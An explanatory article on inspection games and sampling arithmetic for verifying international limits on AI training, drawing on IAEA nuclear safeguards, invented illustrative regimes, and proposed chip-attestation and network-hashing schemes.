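# Inspection games and combined detection probability in layered AI verification

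## What an inspection game is and what AI verification must catch

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one player, the inspectorate, checks whether another, the inspected party, follows a rule. The inspectorate cannot check everything, and the inspected party may gain by breaking the rule in secret. Analysts built the first such models around 1960 for arms control, and others have since applied them to nuclear safeguards, tax audits, customs patrols and ticket checks on trains. An international agreement to limit AI development would pose the same problem. A state or company could promise not to train an AI system above a certain size and then secretly train one, and the inspectorate would have to rely on several instruments at once, each of which can fail.

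### Two players and two errors

The inspectorate, which might be an international agency or the government of a rival state, examines the evidence and decides whether to raise an alarm. If the inspected party broke the rule, the inspectorate fails to raise an alarm (a miss) with probability β, so the detection probability p is 1 − β. If the party complied, the inspectorate raises a false alarm with probability α. This is a hypothesis test with compliance as the null hypothesis. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) extend such a test into a game by letting the inspected party manipulate the data.

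Reducing false alarms generally means missing more violations. Suppose an inspectorate reads a power meter at a data center and compares the reading with the power that the declared work should need. Both the meter and the estimate are slightly off, so the inspectorate must decide how large a gap justifies an accusation. If the threshold is too small, it will accuse honest operators whose cooling plant ran hard in a hot week, but a large threshold lets a modest secret training run go undetected. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) points out that, in general, the miss probability tends towards one as the false alarm probability tends towards zero. Some checks largely avoid this tradeoff. An inspector who looks for a numbered chip in its rack either finds it or does not, so an honest operator is unlikely to be falsely accused, though the inspector may still choose the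 wrong racks.

Factory inspectors also draw samples and make both kinds of error, but in an inspection game the inspected party may try to avoid detection. Suppose a data center has ten halls and the inspectorate can visit one a month. If a machine fails in a random hall, any schedule catches the failure that month with probability 1/10, so a fixed rota works as well as a lottery. But a developer with a secret training run will read the rota and put the run in a hall that is not due for a visit, which reduces the probability to zero. Drawing the hall by lot restores it to 1/10 whatever the developer does. Avenhaus and Krieger also distinguish inspection games from search problems, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine in war, because the submarine breaks no rule by hiding. Inspection games and quality control still overlap somewhat, since engineers have applied one inspection model to maintenance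 by assuming, pessimistically, that equipment fails at the worst possible moment.

### From test bans to nuclear safeguards

The field began at RAND, an American research institute that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) considered how likely it is that the risk of detection fails to deter a violator who expects the gain to outweigh the consequences. Dresher (1962) then published *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, which contains what Avenhaus and Krieger believe to be the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. In Dresher's game, the inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. Dresher pointed out that the violator may tamper with the population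 from which the inspector draws the sample, so the inspector needs a plan that holds up against tampering, not just the sample size that ordinary sampling theory would give.

In Dresher's model, one side's gain equals the other's loss. Real agreements are seldom like that. When an inspectorate exposes a violation, the violator suffers, but the inspectorate is also worse off than if nobody had cheated. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) allows for such shared losses. It also lets the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance, which fixes the probability of each action but leaves the actual choice random, so the opponent cannot predict it. The other player cannot make a similar announcement, because it has promised to comply and cannot openly threaten to break its word. The sequel, *The inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler,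 1967), examines how the game depends on a system of detectors, which is close to the problem of layered verification.

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the field's history into three phases. Until about 1968, the models dealt with a nuclear test ban and paid less attention to measurement error. The second phase followed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants. The IAEA relies on material accountancy. At the end of a period, it compares the amount of nuclear material in the books with the amount physically present and must judge whether measurement error can explain the difference, so the models had to include false alarms. From 1985, the field had to deal with treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and with the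 perceived failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea.

The IAEA's stated aim is to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". Its verification system remains the most elaborate of its kind, and is nearly the only one for which inspection games have worked well. Avenhaus and Krieger, who have good reason to promote the theory, concede that serious applications of game theory are still rare and that verification systems outside nuclear safeguards have used these models less than they might. For AI, the models are more likely to help structure a verification regime than to provide a record of proven results.

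### A game solved in full

In the smallest inspection game, the inspectorate chooses whether to inspect, the inspected party chooses whether to comply or violate, and neither sees the other's choice first. In this version, an inspection always detects a violation if there is one. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the inspectorate's first in each cell.

| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
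|---|---|---|
| **No inspection** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Inspection** | −0.1, 0 | −0.2, −2 |

The inspectorate loses 0.1 when it inspects and finds nothing, 0.2 when it catches a violation, because the rule was still broken, and 1 when it does not inspect and a violation occurs. If the inspected party violates the rule, it gains 1 when there is no inspection and loses 2 when there is one.

In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. No pair of fixed choices meets that condition in this game. If the inspectorate always inspects, the inspected party complies. Inspections are then wasted, so the inspectorate does better to stop. Once it stops, the inspected party does better to violate, and the inspectorate then does better to inspect again. The game therefore has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies.

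Let x be the probability that the inspectorate inspects. Compliance gives the inspected party 0. A violation gives it −2 with probability x and +1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 3x. If that average were above zero the party would always violate, and if it were below zero the party would always comply, and either way the chase just described would start over. The average must therefore be exactly zero:

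1 − 3x = 0, so x = 1/3.

The same reasoning fixes the probability y of a violation. If the inspectorate inspects, it gets −0.1 when the other side complies and −0.2 when it violates, an average of −0.1 − 0.1y. If it stays at home, it gets −y. It will randomize only if the two are equal:

−0.1 − 0.1y = −y, so y = 1/9.

In equilibrium, the inspectorate inspects a third of the time and the inspected party violates a ninth of the time. The probability of a violation with an inspection is 1/27, and the probability of a violation without one is 2/27, so two in three violations escape detection. The inspected party's average payoff is 0, no more than it would get by complying, and the inspectorate's is −1/9.

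Raising the penalty from 2 to 5 leaves the violation rate at 1/9, though most people would expect it to fall. Each side's probability depends on the *other* side's payoffs, so the penalty does not appear in the equation that determines y. It changes the inspection rate instead. The condition for the inspected party becomes 1 − 6x = 0, and x falls from 1/3 to 1/6, because with a harsher penalty half as many inspections are enough to keep the inspected party indifferent between violating and complying. The inspectorate makes fewer fruitless visits, but five in six violations now escape detection instead of two in three. These two effects cancel exactly, so the inspectorate's average payoff stays at −1/9. The violation rate could not settle below 1/9, because inspection would no longer be worth its cost, the inspectorate would stop inspecting, and violating would become profitable again.

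Changing the inspectorate's own payoffs does reduce violations in this equilibrium. If a fruitless inspection lowers its payoff by 0.05 instead of 0.1 and all else stays the same, the violation rate falls to 1/17. If instead an uninspected violation lowers its payoff by 2 rather than 1, the rate falls to 1/19. Either change makes the inspectorate more willing to inspect, so the other side has to violate less often to keep it indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

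Penalties can still be useful, because the result assumes that the inspectorate cannot commit to an inspection rate. If it announces a rate slightly above 1/3 and sticks to it, the other side has a reason to comply always. It is also doubtful that governments decide at random whether to break a treaty. The 1/9 is more plausible as the share of violators among many inspected parties, or as the probability the inspectorate assigns to a violation by a single party.

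A more serious simplification for AI is that inspections in this game never miss. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) calls this assumption "perfect capture", and the literature has a separate class of imperfect inspection games without it. Suppose instead that an inspection finds a violation with probability p, and that an undetected violator keeps the gain of 1. The chance of being caught is then x times p, which must reach 1/3. An inspection that works 60 percent of the time must take place with probability 5/9. If it works less than a third of the time, even constant inspection is not enough.

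### What an AI agreement must catch

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider two violations: an unauthorized training run and an unauthorized data center. Their ten detection methods range from satellite imagery and customs records to chips that report their own use. They list a way to evade each method that needs no access to the suspect state. A violator can hide a data center underground and pump its heat into a lake, buy equipment through shell companies, or keep the organization small enough that nobody reveals the violation. They conclude that no single method is foolproof and hope that combining methods will work better.

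To see which combinations would do, one needs a list of everything that could go wrong. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, derive one by keeping account of computing power. Electricity has too many other uses to account for, and algorithms and data take up too little space to find, but frontier AI needs thousands of specialized chips running for months. In their scheme, developers and cloud companies declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they have used them for. The inspectorate then has four things to establish, which Baker and colleagues label as subgoals:

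- **1.A** The declared work is what really ran on the chips. A developer might report a harmless model and have trained a different one.
- **1.B** The declared work obeys the rules. An honest declaration can still describe a model that lacks a required approval or has learned from prohibited biological data.
- **2.A** The declared clusters did no other large-scale work besides what the developer reported.
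- **2.B** No large clusters exist that nobody declared, whether in hidden buildings, inside known data centers or scattered over many small sites.

If all four hold, no large violation is left over unless it is split between declared and hidden chips. This is because every use of chips is either declared or undeclared, and every undeclared use happens on either declared or hidden chips. But a party might run half of a forbidden job on hidden chips and the other half as unreported work in a declared data center, and stay under the limit in both places. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the agreement's overall threshold.

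### Six layers, and how much of them exists

A layer is one means of verification, such as chip attestation or on-site inspection, that can miss a violation. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, but they use the word more strictly, for a family of similar mechanisms that together cover all four subgoals. One complete layer could therefore in principle be enough for verification, and each additional layer adds redundancy.

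The first sits inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can then sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model. This gives the inspectorate the clearest possible view, because it does not have to infer anything from outside. But the inspectorate must trust hardware that the inspected party owns and may have designed, and such hardware has a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Many hardware flaws cannot be fixed once the chip has left the factory, and replacing four million leading chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

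Two further layers would monitor the chips with separate devices, without modifying the chips themselves. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, and analysts would compare it with the declared work. The strongest version, which captures all traffic between chips, requires manufacturers to redesign the hardware around them. Analog sensors would measure power draw, heat or electromagnetic signals to estimate how much computing took place, while trusted chips elsewhere re-run random stretches of the declared training to check whether the results match. Both kinds of device could be fitted to existing chips, but neither is very precise. A party may also be able to fake results that it never computed, so the re-runs need further tests to catch forgeries.

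The remaining three layers rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence services. Secrets are hard to keep among hundreds of colleagues, and the papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, respectively. These layers also support the technical ones, because tampering with a technical layer takes people, and someone may talk about it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well these layers would work. A violator could confine the project to a few vetted and closely watched people, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people need to know about it.

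An inspectorate could use several verification layers today. The personnel layers need little preparation, and states already run intelligence services and buy satellite images. Confidential computing is also on the market, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it. This hardware feature lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports a demonstration in which the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used such technology to run mutually inspected code on data that each side kept from the other. He thinks the approach could be applied at scale now.

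Baker and colleagues sound more pessimistic, and expect violators to be able to circumvent the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. Their disagreement with Harack is smaller than it seems, because he has commercial models in mind. He too would not rely on today's confidential computing against a determined effort by the United States or China, which is the case that matters for a treaty between them. For that case he proposes a stronger form, in which the inspected party's hardware produces a cryptographic fingerprint of each computation and both sides later check the fingerprints in a neutral data center under joint guard. He estimates that a complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Baker and colleagues also list suitable network taps, tamper-proof server enclosures and jointly secured clusters for re-running work as things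 still to develop. They found that, as of early 2025, most of the problems on their list received little or no research.

### An invented regime with three routes

The example below uses numbers to make it easier to see how layers combine. No AI agreement exists to take them from, so the regime is invented and all its figures are illustrative. Its parties ban training runs above a threshold of total computation. They declare their large clusters and the work done on them, and an inspectorate checks the declarations.

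A route is one way of committing the violation. On Route A (subgoal 1.A), a developer trains the forbidden model at a declared data center and reports the training as something else. On Route B (subgoal 2.A), it uses declared chips for a run that it never reports. On Route C (subgoal 2.B), it builds a hidden data center. Subgoal 1.B needs no route under a rule this simple, because a developer that truthfully declares a run above the threshold has reported its own violation.

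| Route | Layers that watch it, with the detection probability of each (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| **A**: misreported work at a declared data center | Chip attestation 0.6; re-running samples of declared work 0.5; staff interviews 0.3 |
| **B**: undeclared work on declared chips | Power sensors 0.5; network taps 0.4 |
| **C**: hidden data center | Satellite imagery 0.3; tracking of chips from factory to disposal 0.4; national intelligence 0.2 |

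Each figure is the chance that one layer, working alone, finds a single forbidden run within the time the regime allows. The literature offers some support for the order of the figures but none for their values. Chip attestation gets the highest figure because it observes the computation directly. Satellite imagery gets a low one because Baker and colleagues count it only as a supplement that a competent violator can evade by building underground or disguising the site.

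In the two-by-two game, a small change in detection probability can reverse a developer's decision to cheat. Suppose a developer on Route C gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. If satellites that watch all the time are the only layer, it succeeds with probability 0.7 and its average payoff is 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, so it gains by cheating. With chip tracking alone, the probability of success falls to 0.6 and the average payoff to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so cheating leaves it worse off. The two detection probabilities differ by only 0.1, and nobody can currently measure them to within that margin.

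## Setting a detection goal and choosing a sample size

In the invented regime, each detection probability is the chance that a layer finds one forbidden training run within the time allowed. The example so far specifies neither the size of the run nor the time allowed, and the probabilities mean little without them. Satellites that find a hidden data center with probability 0.3 over ten years are little use against a run that takes two months. A check that nearly always detects 5,000 misused chips may hardly ever detect ten. The inspectorate has to decide how large a violation it wants to find, and how soon, before it can work out how many items to examine.

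### How the IAEA fixes the amount and the time

The IAEA bases its detection goals on what a state would need to make a nuclear weapon. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

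| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in pure compounds such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built the plants it needs, rehearsed the process with dummy parts and finished the weapon's non-nuclear parts. However, they exclude transport and final assembly.

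The agency's inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component, because a state can divert material slowly or all at once. In a protracted diversion, the state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity between stock-takings. Inspectors look for this when they balance the material accounts. In an abrupt diversion, the state takes the whole amount at once. Plutonium metal taken in early January could be made into weapon parts by the end of the month, so a yearly stock-taking would come too late and inspectors have to visit in between.

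The agency specifies a probability only at this stage, when it sets performance targets such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. It sets these targets in the approach it draws up for each state, which is an internal document. The glossary gives one example, a 50 percent chance of detecting gross defects (items from which all or most of the material is missing) when inspectors verify fresh fuel. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agency uses detection probability to measure effectiveness both when it plans an inspection and when it evaluates one afterward.

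An inspection game can account for time in two ways, which Avenhaus and Krieger call "playing for time" and "critical time". When the players play for time, the inspectorate tries to find a violation as soon as possible after it starts. With a critical time, the inspectorate wins only if it finds the violation before a deadline. The critical-time version seems to fit a forbidden training run better. A developer can copy a finished model onto a few drives and take it anywhere, so the response window probably closes at about the time the run ends, and finding the run a day later may be nearly as bad as finding it a year later.

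### Bennett's objection

A technical target of this kind does not reflect how much a state wants to cheat. For the developer in the two-by-two game, cheating stops being worthwhile once the detection probability passes 1/3. For a developer that would gain four times as much from success and lose the same from failure, the threshold is 2/3. If the inspectorate aims for 50 percent everywhere, it wastes effort on the first developer and fails to deter the second.

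Avenhaus and Krieger recall that this question caused controversy at the IAEA. With a single state, they argue, an inspectorate can reason either from the state's gains and losses or from a required detection probability, since each can be converted into the other. With several states that have different incentives, no single probability can represent all their gains and losses. Administrators at the agency tried to use one anyway, and claimed to have good reasons. The American statistician Carl Bennett commented that the administrators were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem", and Avenhaus and Krieger clearly agree with him.

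Still, the administrators had a point, because an agency that rated its members by their temptation to cheat would have to defend the ratings to them, and any state with a high rating would take it as an accusation. Avenhaus and Krieger themselves quote a comparison with airport security, which treats every handbag as if it might contain something forbidden, without suspecting any particular passenger. Equal treatment probably makes inspections easier to accept, even if it makes them less efficient.

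The IAEA has since come to treat states differently in some respects. The criteria it developed between 1988 and 1995 prescribed the same checks for each type of facility, whichever state it was in. The agency now designs an approach for each state, using six factors that include the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting and its cooperation with inspectors. But when the agency analyses the paths to a weapon, it does not judge whether the state intends to follow one, and it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". It therefore adjusts for a state's capabilities but not for its intentions, which were the subject of Bennett's objection.

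An AI agreement would have fewer parties but face the same difficulty. If only two or three states could train a forbidden model, they could in principle negotiate a separate target for each, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept a higher target than the other's.

### From a computing threshold to chips and days

No one has settled how much secret AI work would be equivalent to 8 kilograms of plutonium. Cankaya lists this as an open question in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and asks whether a cheater would need several secret training runs to defeat a treaty meant to slow AI development. The answer depends on the treaty's purpose. A ban on one dangerous capability might fail after one run, while a general slowdown could probably survive a few small ones.

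Suppose the parties have nevertheless agreed on a threshold, stated as a total number of computing operations. An inspector cannot examine a total, but can examine chips. The two are related by

C = r × v × u × t,

where C is the total computation, r is the number of chips, v is the top speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed that the run achieves in practice, and t is the running time.

Suppose, for illustration, that the invented regime sets its threshold at 10²⁴ operations, that each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a large run achieves 40 percent of that rate. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the forbidden run takes about 29,000 chip-days. A developer could finish it in 58 days with 500 chips, in about three days with 10,000, or in almost eight years with ten.

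The inspectorate therefore needs both the threshold and a time limit to decide how many misused chips to look for. A developer would need at least 482 chips to reach the threshold within 60 days, so if the parties want to catch any run that could finish in that time, a goal of detecting 500 misused chips is about right.

The conversion also goes out of date. If the next generation of chips is twice as fast, 250 of them can do the work of 500 in the same time. The safety margin that Baker and colleagues suggest, half the threshold for each subgoal, also halves the number of chips. Better algorithms don't change the number of chip-days at the threshold, but they may let a run below it produce a model that the parties meant to prevent, and the parties would then have to lower the threshold.

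### How many chips to check

Suppose a data center declares N chips, and r of them have been used for forbidden work. The inspectorate picks n chips at random and examines how each has been used since the last visit. Assume for now that the examination correctly identifies whether each chip was misused.

The inspectorate misses the violation only if every chip in the sample is honest. The first chip is honest with probability (N − r)/N. If it is, then N − r − 1 honest chips remain among N − 1, and so on through the sample. The probability of a miss is the product

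β = (N − r)/N × (N − r − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − r − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

This is exact but awkward to solve for n. It is easier to follow the misused chips instead. Each one has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If the escapes were independent, all r of them would escape with probability

β ≈ (1 − n/N)^r.

They are not quite independent. Once one misused chip has escaped, the same n places in the sample are spread over the N − 1 others, so the next misused chip is slightly more likely to be picked. The approximation therefore makes a miss look a little more likely than it is, which is an error on the safe side. Taking the r-th root and rearranging gives the sample size:

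n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r)).

Suppose a data center has N = 10,000 chips and the inspectorate accepts a 10 percent chance of a miss. If the developer misuses 500 chips, 0.1^(1/500) is about 0.9954 and the inspectorate needs 46 samples. (By the exact product, 45 would just be enough.) If the developer misuses ten chips, 0.1^(1/10) is about 0.794 and the inspectorate needs about 2,060 samples, roughly a fifth of the chips in the data center.

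A sample of 46 chips out of 10,000 is enough when 5 percent are misused, because the required sample size depends mainly on the share of misused chips. Each draw has about a 5 percent chance of finding one, so a data center with 5,000 misused chips among 100,000 also needs a sample of about 46. A treaty threshold, however, fixes the number of misused chips, not their share. If a developer needs 500 chips and hides them among 100,000 instead of 10,000, the sample has to grow to 460. Large data centers are therefore harder to police, which gives a developer that plans to cheat some incentive to build one.

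A sample size chosen to detect one violation also determines the chance of detecting any other. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers from the IAEA and American laboratories, uses simulation to estimate the probability that nuclear inspections will detect diversions ranging from zero to two significant quantities. The table gives detection probabilities for different violations at the illustrative data center, all with one sample of 46 chips.

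| Chips misused | Length of the forbidden run | Chance that one sample of 46 finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 100% |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 99% |
| 500 | 58 days | 91% |
| 100 | 289 days | 37% |
| 10 | 7.9 years | 4.5% |

The last two rows are less alarming than they look, because the inspectorate has many chances to detect a run that takes years. If it draws a fresh sample of 46 chips every 60 days, it will sample 48 times during the run on ten chips. The run escapes each sample with probability 0.955 and all of them with probability 0.11, so the chance of catching it before it finishes is about 89 percent, almost the same as for the run on 500 chips. The forbidden run needs a fixed number of chip-days, and an inspectorate that samples at a steady rate has roughly the same chance of hitting one of them however the developer spreads them out. The inspectorate needs a sample of 2,060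 only if it must find ten misused chips in a single visit, which seems unnecessary with this threshold.

The first row is the most dangerous case. Any sample would reveal a run on 10,000 chips, but a developer that starts the day after an inspection will have had the finished model for about eight weeks when the inspectors return. A larger sample would not lead to earlier detection. As with the abrupt diversion of plutonium, the inspectorate can only inspect more often or install equipment that monitors activity between visits.

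### Unequal chips and imperfect tests

The formula treats all chips as equal, and IAEA sampling plans make a similar assumption. The agency divides nuclear material into strata, which are groups of similar items, and treats every item in a stratum as having the same mass. It then assumes that the operator empties as few items as possible to collect a significant quantity. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the masses vary. The number of items the operator must falsify is then no longer fixed, so the sample size needed to detect the falsification also varies.

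A data center with old and new chips has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 chips are four times as fast as the rest. The developer can run the forbidden job on 125 fast chips instead of 500 ordinary ones, so a plain random sample would have to grow from 46 to 183. If the inspectorate samples the fast chips as a separate stratum, it needs 19 from that group and 42 from the other 9,000, or 61 in all. A developer that splits the job evenly between the two groups still faces about a 90 percent chance of detection.

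An examination can also miss misused chips that are in the sample. If it detects only 80 percent of them, each misused chip has a probability of 0.8n/N of being both sampled and detected. The miss probability becomes (1 − 0.8n/N)^r, and the required sample is the old one divided by 0.8. For 500 misused chips, the sample rises from 46 to 58.

That is little extra work to make up for a fairly poor test, and it suggests that inspectorates should often prefer a quick, cheap check on many chips to a perfect one on a few. But this works only if the test's failures on different chips are independent. A developer that has found a way to fool the test on one chip will use it on all of them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it has found such a trick and that otherwise the test works perfectly. The test still recognizes 80 percent of misused chips on average, but 46 samples now give a detection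 probability of about 72 percent, and even examining all 10,000 chips would not raise it above 80 percent. Inspectorates cannot use a sampling formula to tell whether failures are independent or shared, so they need other evidence about the accuracy of the individual checks.

### A few large falsifications or many small ones

So far, each chip has been either used as declared or misused, and the inspectorate has only had to count. This is *attribute sampling*. In the form Avenhaus and Krieger describe, it produces no false alarms, and the inspectorate errs only when its sample contains no falsified items. In *variable sampling*, the inspectorate compares a measured quantity with the declared value, as with the power meter, so false alarms are possible.

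Even rare false alarms cause problems in a large sample. If a test wrongly flags one honest chip in a hundred, a sample of 46 has a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a sample of 2,060 produces about 20 on average. Cankaya notes that a mismatch in an AI data center might come from a deliberate violation, a cosmic ray that flips a bit, or a mistake in the inspectorate's own software. If the inspectorate treats every fault as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, a cheater can pass off real evidence as a malfunction. He recommends that the parties test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and that they agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigative steps that end in a finding of either error or malice.

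Measurement error also lets the inspected party choose between falsifying a few items heavily and falsifying many items slightly. IAEA analysts call it a gross defect when an item lacks most of its material, a partial defect when it lacks a substantial part, and a bias defect when the loss is small enough to resemble a measurement error. Inspectors can find a gross defect with a crude instrument as long as the item is in the sample. When bias defects are spread over many items, almost any sample will contain some, but they are hard to recognize.

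Suppose the inspectorate can measure how much undeclared work a chip has done, as a percentage of its capacity, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. It samples 46 chips and raises an alarm if any of them reads above 30 percent. An honest data center then triggers an alarm about 6 percent of the time. The developer needs the equivalent of 500 chips' full capacity for undeclared work. It can use all the capacity of 500 chips, half the capacity of 1,000, or 5 percent of the capacity of every chip in the building. The inspectorate could instead average the 46 readings and raise an alarm if the average is above 2.3 percent, which gives about the same false alarm rate. The table shows the chance of an alarm in each case (all figures are illustrative).

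| What the developer takes | Testing each chip separately | Testing the average of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| All of 500 chips | 91% | 77% |
| Half of 1,000 chips | 99% | 85% |
| 5% of all 10,000 chips | 25% | 97% |

If the inspectorate tests chips one at a time, the developer should spread the work as thinly as possible, because a reading of 5 points is hard to distinguish from random error. Averaging the readings makes the shift easier to detect, since random errors largely cancel but a shift of the same size on every chip does not. A developer that expects averaging should therefore concentrate the work on 500 chips, because the sample may contain only one or two of them and the readings from the other chips dilute the evidence. The halfway option is never the best choice against either test.

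If the inspectorate uses both tests on the same sample, each row has at least a 91 percent chance of an alarm, but the false alarm rate can be up to 12 percent. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* studies a similar approach for nuclear material. According to the paper, the IAEA's plans assume that inspectors compare each item with a threshold. The paper adds a statistic that sums the differences over a whole stratum and detects bias defects better.

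The average cancels only errors that differ from chip to chip. If the inspectorate's sensors all read 3 points too high, it will wrongly accuse an honest developer about two times in three, and a larger sample will raise that rate. It is also uncertain whether a developer could run a large training job on 5 percent of every chip, since the chips in such a job have to exchange data constantly. An inspectorate would want engineers to settle that question before it designed a test to detect such a job.

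### Sampling records instead of chips

A random sample is useful only if the inspected party cannot correct its declaration after it learns which items the inspectorate has drawn. Nuclear operators may try to do so by borrowing material from another plant during an inspection or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. One IAEA remedy is the mailbox declaration. The operator of a fuel plant, for example, reports its receipts and shipments daily to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at short notice to compare the plant with what the operator has already reported.

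The problem is sharper with AI chips, because a chip keeps no trace of last month's work unless someone has arranged for it to. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model) proposes a way to do this. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that explained them. Shavit also wanted to track chips from the factory onwards, since inspectors cannot learn about undeclared chips by sampling declared ones. The scheme matches the formula above almost exactly, with chips as the items. Its weakness is that the inspectorate must trust software on hardware that the developer owns.

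Cankaya tries to avoid that by sampling the traffic between the machines. His design places simple recording devices on the network links into and out of groups of servers. For each small batch of traffic, a device computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The inspectorate receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. At any later time, the inspectorate can pick hashes at random and demand the matching data.

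The developer then takes the data to an isolated set of computers inside its own data center. Some belong to the inspectorate, some to the developer and some to a third party. Each group of computers checks that the data match the hash, reruns the declared computation and compares the result with the recorded output. Only an agreed verdict leaves the room. If the data are missing or do not match their hash, the developer fails the check outright. If the data match but the computation gives a different output, the declaration may be false or the equipment faulty, and an investigation follows.

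Because the developer commits itself before the inspectorate chooses, the inspectorate does not have to decide in advance what to look for. It can re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater has to worry about detection methods that do not exist yet. This helps deterrence more than it helps timely detection. A violation found in two-year-old records may still lead to a penalty, but the response window will have closed long before.

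Cankaya's sampling arithmetic uses the share of false records, p, instead of their number. If checking a false record always reveals it, n checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks give the inspectorate a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. When 0.1 percent are false, it needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These sample sizes do not depend on the total number of records, so the method stays practical even when a data center produces billions of them.

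Cankaya works through an example for inference, the everyday use of a trained model to answer requests. The example uses zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that a given model produced a given answer without revealing the model or the request. These proofs could eventually replace the isolated room, but they are slow to generate. One published system needed 803 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU) to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 108 proofs a day. He assumes a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day.

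| GPUs making proofs | Proofs per day | Share of false requests that a clean day rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 110 | above 2.7% |
| 10 | about 1,100 | above 0.28% |
| 100 | about 11,000 | above 0.028% |
| 1,000 | about 108,000 | above 0.0028% |

With 100 GPUs, the developer would prove only one request in 1.6 million. For a model a hundred times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much computation if the published system's trend continues, though nobody has demonstrated this at that size.

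Whether 0.028 percent is good enough depends on the size of the violation. It amounts to nearly 5 million requests a day, which is far too many if the treaty forbids even a single use, such as help with a biological weapon. The same audit looks very strong if the treaty forbids large training runs. Suppose a developer used 500 of the 200,000 GPUs for the forbidden run described earlier, and the same share of its records, 0.25 percent, was false. Catching this with 90 percent probability would take about 920 checks. A single GPU making proofs would finish them in nine days, early in the 58-day run.

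That result assumes that forbidden work leaves false records in proportion to its size, which is the assumption most likely to fail. In Cankaya's design, the default devices record traffic on the links that carry requests and answers. A training run mostly exchanges data between chips inside the group, and little of that traffic crosses those links. To cover training, he writes, the inspectorate would have to draw the boundary around a whole cluster or put devices on the much faster internal links, where they could probably record only random samples of the traffic. Engineers are still investigating whether they can reliably split the optical signals on such links. A developer might also try to bypass the devices, for example by sending data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically limit such hidden channels to less than a few thousand bits a second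 but should not expect to eliminate them.

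## Combining layers that watch for the same violation

A developer that builds a hidden data center (Route C) has to get past satellite imagery, chip tracking and national intelligence, with detection probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The forbidden run escapes only if all three miss it. If the layers fail independently, the chance of that is the product of their misses,

β = (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336,

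and the combined detection probability is 1 − 0.336, or 66 percent. For k independent layers the rule is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

It gives 86 percent for Route A and 70 percent for Route B, but a developer can choose whichever route suits it.

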